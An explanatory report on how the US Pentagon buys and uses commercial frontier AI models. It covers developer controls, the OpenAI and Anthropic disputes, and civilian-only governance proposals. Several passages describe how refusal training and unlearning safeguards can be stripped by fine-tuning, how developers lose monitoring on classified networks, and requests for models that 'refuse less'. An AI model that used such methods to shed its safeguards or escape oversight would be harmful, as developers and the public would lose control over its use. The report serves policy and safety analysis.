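# Military use of commercial frontier AI models in the United States and China

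## Frontier models, usage rules and the idea of a civilian-only agency

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write software, summarise reports or work through a physics calculation. Developers sell these models to the public, businesses and governments, including armed forces. Since 2024 the leading US developers have dropped or narrowed their bans on military use and signed contracts with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). In China, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, have reported adapting models that American and Chinese companies put online for anyone to download.

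In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Some researchers have proposed a standing international agency to oversee AI, and one detailed proposal would confine it to civilian AI. Whether that limit can work depends on how a company makes a model, whose computers run it, and what the company can still control once a customer has it.

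### From training run to user

Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first gather and clean a vast collection of text, images and other data. They then begin pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights when the model makes mistakes. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the finished weights are a computer file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

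The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also reward the model for answers that people prefer and penalise it for others, which turns a base model into a usable assistant. These steps take much less computing power than pre-training, so developers can make many variants from one base model.

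Some of those are military variants, meaning versions of a commercial model that the developer has trained, configured or licensed differently for defence and intelligence users. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, offers one such family, Claude Gov. A company executive told FedScoop that these models were "custom-built for our national security customers". TechRadar reported that Anthropic had trained them to handle classified information and modified them to "refuse less" when handling it.

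A model then reaches its users in one of several ways. Most people use it on servers that the developer runs or rents, either through an app or through their own software, which sends requests to a programming interface. The weights stay under the developer's control, even when customers fine-tune the model through the same interface, as some developers allow.

Governments often want the model inside computing facilities they have approved, so a cloud company or contractor runs a copy there. Anthropic's product page, *Claude for government*, lists several such routes with different clearances. Claude on Google's cloud is approved at the high level of FedRAMP, the US government's general scheme for vetting cloud services, but not for classified work. Anthropic offers separate "Gov models" on Amazon's cloud for classified use. A classified network is a government computer network for secret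 material, and Impact Levels 6 and 7 are the Pentagon's cloud security tiers for such work. Palantir, a US data-analysis contractor, also supplies Claude to government users.

The remaining route is to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people call these models "open source", but the developers usually keep back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. The best open-weight models are not much weaker than the best closed ones. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind on prominent tests.

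### How developers limit use, and what survives delivery

A developer can use three kinds of control to try to prevent its model from being used for a particular purpose. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can monitor use with filters that screen requests and answers, and it can close accounts. It can also set a usage policy, which is a set of rules, binding by contract or licence, on what customers may do with the model. How well each control works depends on where the model's weights are stored.

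| | Developer's own servers | Classified government network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training to refuse** | In force, though some users find ways round it | In force as delivered; the developer may have loosened it for the customer | Holder can remove it by fine-tuning |
| **Monitoring** | Developer can screen requests and cut off users | Developer cannot see use, by Anthropic's account | Developer has none |
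| **Terms** | Usage policy, with access as leverage | Negotiated contract, hard for the developer to check | Licence, useful only against someone a court can reach |

A model's refusals are learned in training and stored in its weights, so they remain when the weights are copied, but further training can remove them. Researchers have had modest success making safeguards that withstand this. One technique, "unlearning", aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it tends to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading versions of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure for methods designed to resist tampering, which fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.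 That is still trivial compared with the original training run.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In one experiment that the *Singapore Consensus* cites, filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities later as post-training safeguards did. OpenAI has also reported that versions of its gpt-oss open-weight models that it fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But these results concern narrow areas of dangerous knowledge. An army that wants a model to translate intercepts, write code or summarise intelligence reports needs the same general abilities that civilian customers pay for, and no developer could filter those out without making the model useless to those customers.

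Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor their requests at all. If the developer ships a filter alongside the model, anyone with the weights can switch it off. The developer also cannot take the model back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who have already saved the file keep it, and nobody can force them to install a corrected version.

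A developer may have as little view of its model on a classified network as it would if the weights were public. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them and no technical ability or "kill switch" to control them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). According to the Associated Press account in Newsday, the company also said it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to describe its powers as small, since it was contesting the government's claim that it was a risk to the military supply chain, but its description fits a network closed to outsiders. It means that any monitoring there is done by the government.

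On paper, a developer's usage terms apply wherever the model's weights are located. To enforce them, the developer has to learn of a breach, identify who committed it and find a court with power over them. A licence for a downloadable model is therefore much easier to enforce against a US defence contractor than against a military laboratory in China. With a government customer, the difficulty starts with agreeing the terms. The Pentagon has sought an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the military use a model for every purpose the law allows, without further limits set by the supplier. Anthropic wanted limits on fully autonomous lethal weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's position, as a federal court in California summarised it in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, was that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe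 for its AI tools to perform.

### Dual use and the civilian-only mandate

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. (Writers on AI safety also use the term more broadly, for anything that can do good or harm.) The two uses overlap unusually far in frontier models, because they share cloud computers, staff and often the model weights. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) discusses one legal consequence. Under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and nobody has settled how that rule applies to a data centre or a model with both kinds of user. Open releases spread the overlap across borders, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists them among the developments in civilian AI that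 could change how countries compete in military technology.

China encourages this overlap through military-civil fusion, a state policy of sharing technology, firms and research between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Its stated aim is to make the PLA a world-class military. The policy does not by itself show that any given Chinese company works for the PLA.

A civilian-only mandate limits an agency or treaty to AI that is not military, defence or national-security AI. National AI laws often contain a similar carve-out, and the European Union's AI Act is the clearest example, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization with such a mandate, which would set minimum safety standards and certify whether each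 country's regulators enforce them. Member states would refuse imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries specialised chips. The organization is modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

The main reason for leaving the military out is that states rarely accept foreign inspection of their armed forces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. The five recognised nuclear powers need not accept its inspections, the Arms Control Association notes, though all five have volunteered some civilian material and sites. When the United States agreed to wider inspections, it kept a "National Security Exclusion" and sole discretion over when to invoke it. Some of the activities the United States would leave undeclared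 take place at sites belonging to its civil nuclear programme, according to the official analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides settled for watching each other by satellite and other remote means, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). One exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties have declared 97 weapons production facilities for inspection, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but those states had agreed to give up the weapons altogether, which no major power has offered to do with military AI.

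Trager and colleagues had two further reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies were building most of the leading models. By one estimate, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Second, it looked feasible to regulate civilian AI soon, while arms control tends to be slow. They wanted work on rules for military AI to proceed in parallel, and hoped the civilian rules would serve as a trial run.

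Events so far support the view that arms control is slow. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that November with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

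### The question

Suppose a company trains one base model. It sells access to the public, supplies a fine-tuned variant to a defence ministry for a classified network, and puts a smaller version online, where a foreign army's researchers download it. If an international agency were then created with a civilian-only mandate, would that mandate cover a model that serves both the public and an army?

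Whether a civilian-only agency would cover a commercial model used by armed forces depends on how its mandate defines "civilian". Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian unless it was "built under the direct authority of the state" to serve armed forces, spy agencies or similarly sensitive ends, so the test is who built the model. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the distinction depends on the context in which people use the technology. In 2023, when the leading companies still kept their distance from armed forces, the two tests would have classified most models the same way. They may give different results for a commercial model that a defence ministry buys off the shelf, and a variant that a company fine-tunes to a ministry's order is hard to classify under either.

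A mandate also has to specify whether it covers the company, the training run, the weights, a particular variant or a particular use. An agency that examines training runs would be reviewing work done before the model has any military or civilian users. If the mandate covered uses instead, the agency would have to leave out those on classified networks, which even the developer may be unable to monitor.

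## How the Pentagon buys commercial models

The Pentagon describes its approach to AI as "commercial-first", meaning that it pays companies to adapt models they have already built for the public so that the military can use them. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models). Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million, but the announcement did not include the amount it had actually committed. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps.

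Each contract is a two-year Other Transaction Agreement, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. The Pentagon often uses these agreements for prototypes because the agreements are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. They can also be hard for outsiders to follow. The journalist Jack Poulson, who has written about a separate $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, calls public transparency about such agreements "crumbling".

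The military already had other ways to use commercial models. Staff at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, could access several through an Army workspace. Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence, had others built in.

### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out large parts, but the rest shows that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting".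 According to The Intercept, these prototypes later became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The companies and the Pentagon also agreed to share information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data based on military tasks, and brief them on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

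One stated purpose of the Pentagon's briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". The contracts also mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military needs could therefore shape a company's models before their public release, which would make it harder to say that a model was civilian when the company built it. The released pages do not show whether this has happened to any public model.

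Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before some of them announced red lines on autonomous weapons. The contract wording that the article quotes only lists autonomous systems as one area where refined models might help, and the term covers supply drones and network defence as well as weapons.

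Under the contracts, the companies also forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest, because a company can stress the dangers that suit it. According to the contracts, the companies have this role because they know what is coming next, but it is hard for the Pentagon to check their forecasts without the same knowledge.

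An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. It also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one. Another released document includes a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but the company and the Pentagon both say it was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

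### The January 2026 memorandum

Six months after the first contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the terms on which the Pentagon would buy AI. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects to lead the effort. One, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial models.

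Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had not released the wording when LexBlog described the plan. The Pentagon used a similar phrase, "lawful operational use", when it announced its agreements in May 2026.

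Such a clause is only as strict as the law, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argued in a July 2026 letter to Hegseth that the law has wide gaps. She wrote that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons in warfare and that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that is the department's own policy, and Warren asked whether the department planned to change it.

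Similar terms can affect a developer that has no contract with the government. The law firm Thompson Hine describes a separate federal clause under which a contractor licenses the government to use any AI system involved in the work for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause does not define a lawful purpose. It also makes the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance.

In the memorandum, Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to behave as its developers and users intend. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive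 any testing or certification rule not set by statute.

These demands could give suppliers conflicting incentives. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, expects "any lawful use" to conflict with companies' ordinary usage policies and suggests that some may need separate products for the military and everyone else. But 30 days leaves little time to build a separate product. The easiest way to meet the deadline is to give the military the public model under different contract terms, perhaps with light fine-tuning. If suppliers do that, most military variants will stay close to the models that civilians use.

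### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is an online portal where military staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Google's Gemini was the first model available, and officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic stopped the plan to add Claude, and the Pentagon did not add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August 2026. The 30-day target may be more realistic for updates from a supplier that the Pentagon has already approved.

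All three models have clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The memorandum had called for access "at all classification levels", so the portal does not yet meet that goal. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, helps with paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can chat with it, use it to work on files, and set up custom versions for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms.

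On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon said more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. That is a little over 40% of the intended users. They had written "tens of millions of prompts", or roughly 15 to 75 each, so a typical user probably used it a few times a week at most. The figures predate the addition of ChatGPT and Grok, so they describe the use of Google's model. Warren, who quotes the user figure, objected that the Pentagon had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success. The memorandum encourages this focus on use, since it instructs officials to base future funding mainly on measures of use and "mission impact".

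### Eight suppliers for classified networks

The same day, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the approvals cover Impact Level 6 and, for the most highly classified systems, Impact Level 7.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the suppliers included makers of proprietary models, "open source" providers and infrastructure companies. He gave examples only for infrastructure, naming Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The table sorts the other companies by what they are known to make.

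| What they supply | Companies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed models** | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok |
| **Open-weight models** | Nvidia, Reflection | Nvidia's Nemotron; Reflection had released no model by July 2026 |
| **Hosting and infrastructure** | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle | Run models for other suppliers |

Michael called the use of open models "a new effort here at the department". The Pentagon can keep its own copy of the weights, so it does not depend on the developer's continued cooperation. Hosting companies run the computers on which the military uses the models, but a rule that covered only AI developers would not apply to them.

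The announcement showed that the Pentagon had approved these suppliers, but not that their models were in use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Warren asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia that had not yet released a model.

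### xAI's role

xAI won its 2025 contract soon after an update to Grok had led the chatbot to post racist and antisemitic comments and, in one case, call itself "MechaHitler". On news of the award, it launched a product line called Grok for Government, as reported by Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Musk had recently left a role cutting federal spending from within the White House and had fallen out with President Trump, who had threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts.

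By February 2026 xAI had agreed to supply Grok for classified systems, according to an Axios report that Warren cites. Getting the model ready took longer. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, signed up in May. When Grok was added to GenAI.mil in August, Vincent listed its supplier as Starshield AI, named after SpaceX's brand for government customers. A rule that named a particular company could therefore have stopped covering Grok twice in a year.

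Michael said in September that military users found Grok "way faster" than either Claude or ChatGPT. He did not compare their accuracy, which matters more in intelligence work. Less is public about xAI's terms than about OpenAI's, because OpenAI has published some of its own. Warren asked the Pentagon how the terms it agreed with xAI in February differed from those it agreed with the other suppliers in May. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

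### Replacing Claude

In early 2026 the military depended on one supplier, Anthropic, for frontier AI in classified work. That spring, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov was still the only frontier model on classified networks, and that xAI and OpenAI had signed contracts but were not ready. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government planned to stop using Claude within about six months.

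Commanders could not easily stop using Anthropic's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used them in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban, according to The Intercept. In May the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to Breaking Defense. In June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

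On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*), so Anthropic's lawsuit there did not stop the move. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. A Korean account of that report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*) adds that the Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into so many systems.

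Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. He listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nemotron as the replacements, and said that people building military applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has a commercial reason to say the change caused no disruption, because he credits Palantir's growth to customers' ability to switch models. The BBC's report supports his claim that the military had stopped using Claude, but not his claim that operations were unaffected.

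Michael's argument for using several suppliers does not depend on the dispute. He said the best model changes from month to month, so relying on one company could leave the military with a model that had fallen behind. Using several suppliers also weakens the position of any supplier that wants to limit military use. The Pentagon lost several months of work when Anthropic refused, but other companies were ready to replace it. Within a single year, the switch also changed which commercial models had classified military users, so any official list of "military" models would have needed frequent revision.

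### What the models can and cannot yet do

Sankar has made the largest claim for what AI does in military operations, saying that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, which once took 50 people two weeks. If those 50 people worked eight-hour weekdays, that would cut the labour about a thousandfold. He gave no evidence that the plans were as good, and Palantir sells the system. He also said that AI was not "picking the targets". That can be true even if Central Command used Claude to identify targets, because software can find and rank possible targets before a person chooses among them. We cannot tell from his statement how closely that person checks the list.

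The use of AI for everyday office work looks much less advanced. One official told Vincent that staff must now run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to a meeting. Another said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software through a programming interface or work inside an email inbox. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether Claude is better than the models that replaced it.

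The same official said, "I can't build agents." Yet in May the Pentagon had counted "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the portal, and in July its trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official may have lacked access to the tool. Or the Pentagon may count simple saved assistants as agents, while the official meant software that can act across several systems by itself. Either way, the count is weak evidence that AI is doing much military work without supervision.

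### The undisclosed safeguards

In a letter of 6 July 2026, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight classified-network agreements and for their safeguards on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. She said the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful detail on either, despite earlier requests. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any other company terms that it had refused Anthropic, and how it tests the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She asked for answers by 20 July.

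Publishing a general limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons need not reveal any military operation, and OpenAI has already described some of its limits in public. Secrecy about operations is normal, and some contract details would help an adversary, but Warren asked for unclassified answers only as far as practicable. Because the Pentagon objects to limits set by suppliers, Congress has more reason to ask what rules the department applies instead.

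Democrats have since written to defence officials that the Pentagon put AI adoption ahead of effective governance, and that this may have led to faulty military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

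## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified networks

OpenAI went from a written ban on military use to a contract for classified networks in a little over two years. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The replacement policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others". It still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm but no longer mentioned the military, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. Screenshots in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* show the same change.

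OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses when it rewrote its whole policy page. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted broad principles that people could easily remember and apply. He later added that it hoped to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", and that the new policy would make it possible to discuss them. The second reason explains the deletion better, since "military and warfare" was already easy to understand.

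Felix said the armed forces still could not use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations, as long as the work did not involve weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law.

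According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon was already using the company's models through Microsoft while the old ban was in force. Microsoft had a licence to sell the models on its Azure cloud under different policies. A developer's usage policy may therefore not apply to a customer who buys the same model from another company.

### Early military work

OpenAI's military work began with cybersecurity. Felix's example of a national security project was a plan to build security tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) links this work to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build software that finds and fixes flaws in code. DARPA had announced the competition in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in force. In November 2026, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO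 operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a US company that makes drones and other weapons. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models in Anduril's anti-drone systems to help operators detect, assess and respond to incoming aircraft. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, but its policy still banned using weapons and destroying property, and a system that shoots down drones does both. For the partnership to comply with the policy, OpenAI had to read the ban narrowly or make an exception for defence.

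OpenAI's mid-2025 prototype contract covered both "warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon initially put up $2 million of a possible $200 million, according to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. The company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon wanted the model available for "all lawful uses", without restrictions from the company. OpenAI accepted the wording but kept the model's standard safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that when the service opened in the summer, the Pentagon said its data would stay inside the military version and would not be used to train OpenAI's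 models.

### The classified agreement

OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon for the use of its models on classified networks on 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". The next day OpenAI published a defence of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which included some of the contract language. The company said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

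The published language opens by broadly permitting the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon decides its own operational requirements, and the excerpt does not identify the protocols, so neither phrase gives OpenAI much to enforce.

OpenAI also announced three "red lines", or uses it will not allow. The contract's wording on each is narrower than the company's summary.

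| OpenAI's stated red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **No mass domestic surveillance** | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Monitoring under some constraint; data that is not "private" |
| **No directing autonomous weapons** | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Any case where no such rule requires human control |
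| **No high-stakes automated decisions** | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Any important decision that no rule reserves for a human |

The contract's limit on weapons therefore depends on what other rules require. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on human judgment over the use of force, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment. That requirement already applied to the Pentagon, and it would be largely unnecessary if the contract ruled out all such uses.

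The paragraph on intelligence also restates limits that would bind the Pentagon without the contract. When the Pentagon handles private information, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with the main statutes on intelligence and foreign surveillance. It must also follow Executive Order 12333, which governs much US spying abroad, and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The military may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" other law and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police. Including these limits in the contract gives OpenAI a contractual remedy if the Pentagon breaks them.

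OpenAI says the contract also protects against later changes in the law, because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Only part of the published text clearly supports this. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy" without dates. A court could read those phrases to mean the rules in force when the military uses the system. This matters most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. An unpublished clause may settle which version of the rules applies.

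OpenAI relies more on safeguards outside these paragraphs. It says it will host the models only in the cloud and keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other controls around a model. These include classifiers, which are programs trained to flag certain kinds of requests or answers. OpenAI says this setup will let it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, it would see much more of how its models are used than Anthropic says it could see of Claude's use on classified networks.

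OpenAI claims that its agreement offers stronger protection than Anthropic's earlier one. The best argument for this is that a filter can block a request immediately, while a contractual ban works only after someone discovers a breach. But *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) contrasts the permission for all lawful purposes with the explicit bans that Anthropic sought. If OpenAI's filter blocked a lawful use that the Pentagon wanted, OpenAI could point to its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could point to its right to use the system for any lawful purpose. The published clauses do not specify which would take precedence.

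They also do not mention the safety stack, the restriction to cloud hosting or the role of OpenAI's staff, all of which come from the company's own description. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the contract papers may cover them.

OpenAI says cleared engineers will help the government and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Under the released amendment, the engineers' role is to help government employees set up and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept. Engineers there might notice misuse, but nothing made public gives them the power to stop it.

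OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. In deciding whether to do so, it would have to consider Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI opposed that designation and says it told the government so.

### Domestic surveillance and the March additions

Critics quickly pointed out that the surveillance terms left room for lawful purchases of Americans' personal data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that an agency could buy huge amounts of such data, let AI analyse it, and "end up, in effect, engaging in mass surveillance". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted that the original contract language covered only "private information", which might not include data on open sale. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*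 (Field, 2026) also disputed Altman's account of what the law forbids.

Altman went back to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

One of the new clauses bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal data. The mention of commercial data closes the gap that Jain described, and the Pentagon would find it hard to argue later that purchased data falls outside the deal.

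The additions still leave room for some surveillance of people in the United States. Critics in a March article by The Intercept (2026) objected to the word "intentionally". US agencies that monitor foreigners also collect the messages Americans exchange with them, and call this collection incidental. An agency could argue that using AI to search those messages was not intentional surveillance of Americans. US surveillance law also generally defines "US persons" as citizens and permanent residents, which excludes many other people living in the country.

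OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, so excluding it removes one of the most likely users for large-scale surveillance. But neither of the two clauses OpenAI quoted contains this promise, and The Intercept reported doubts that it was binding. The promise also does not cover all intelligence work, since the combatant commands have their own intelligence staff. The contract includes rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that both sides expected some.

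On 3 March Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. In September OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, including the one on mass domestic surveillance. He did not say whether it contained the March clauses word for word. OpenAI has not published the full contract and did not answer The Intercept's earlier requests for specific language.

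### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

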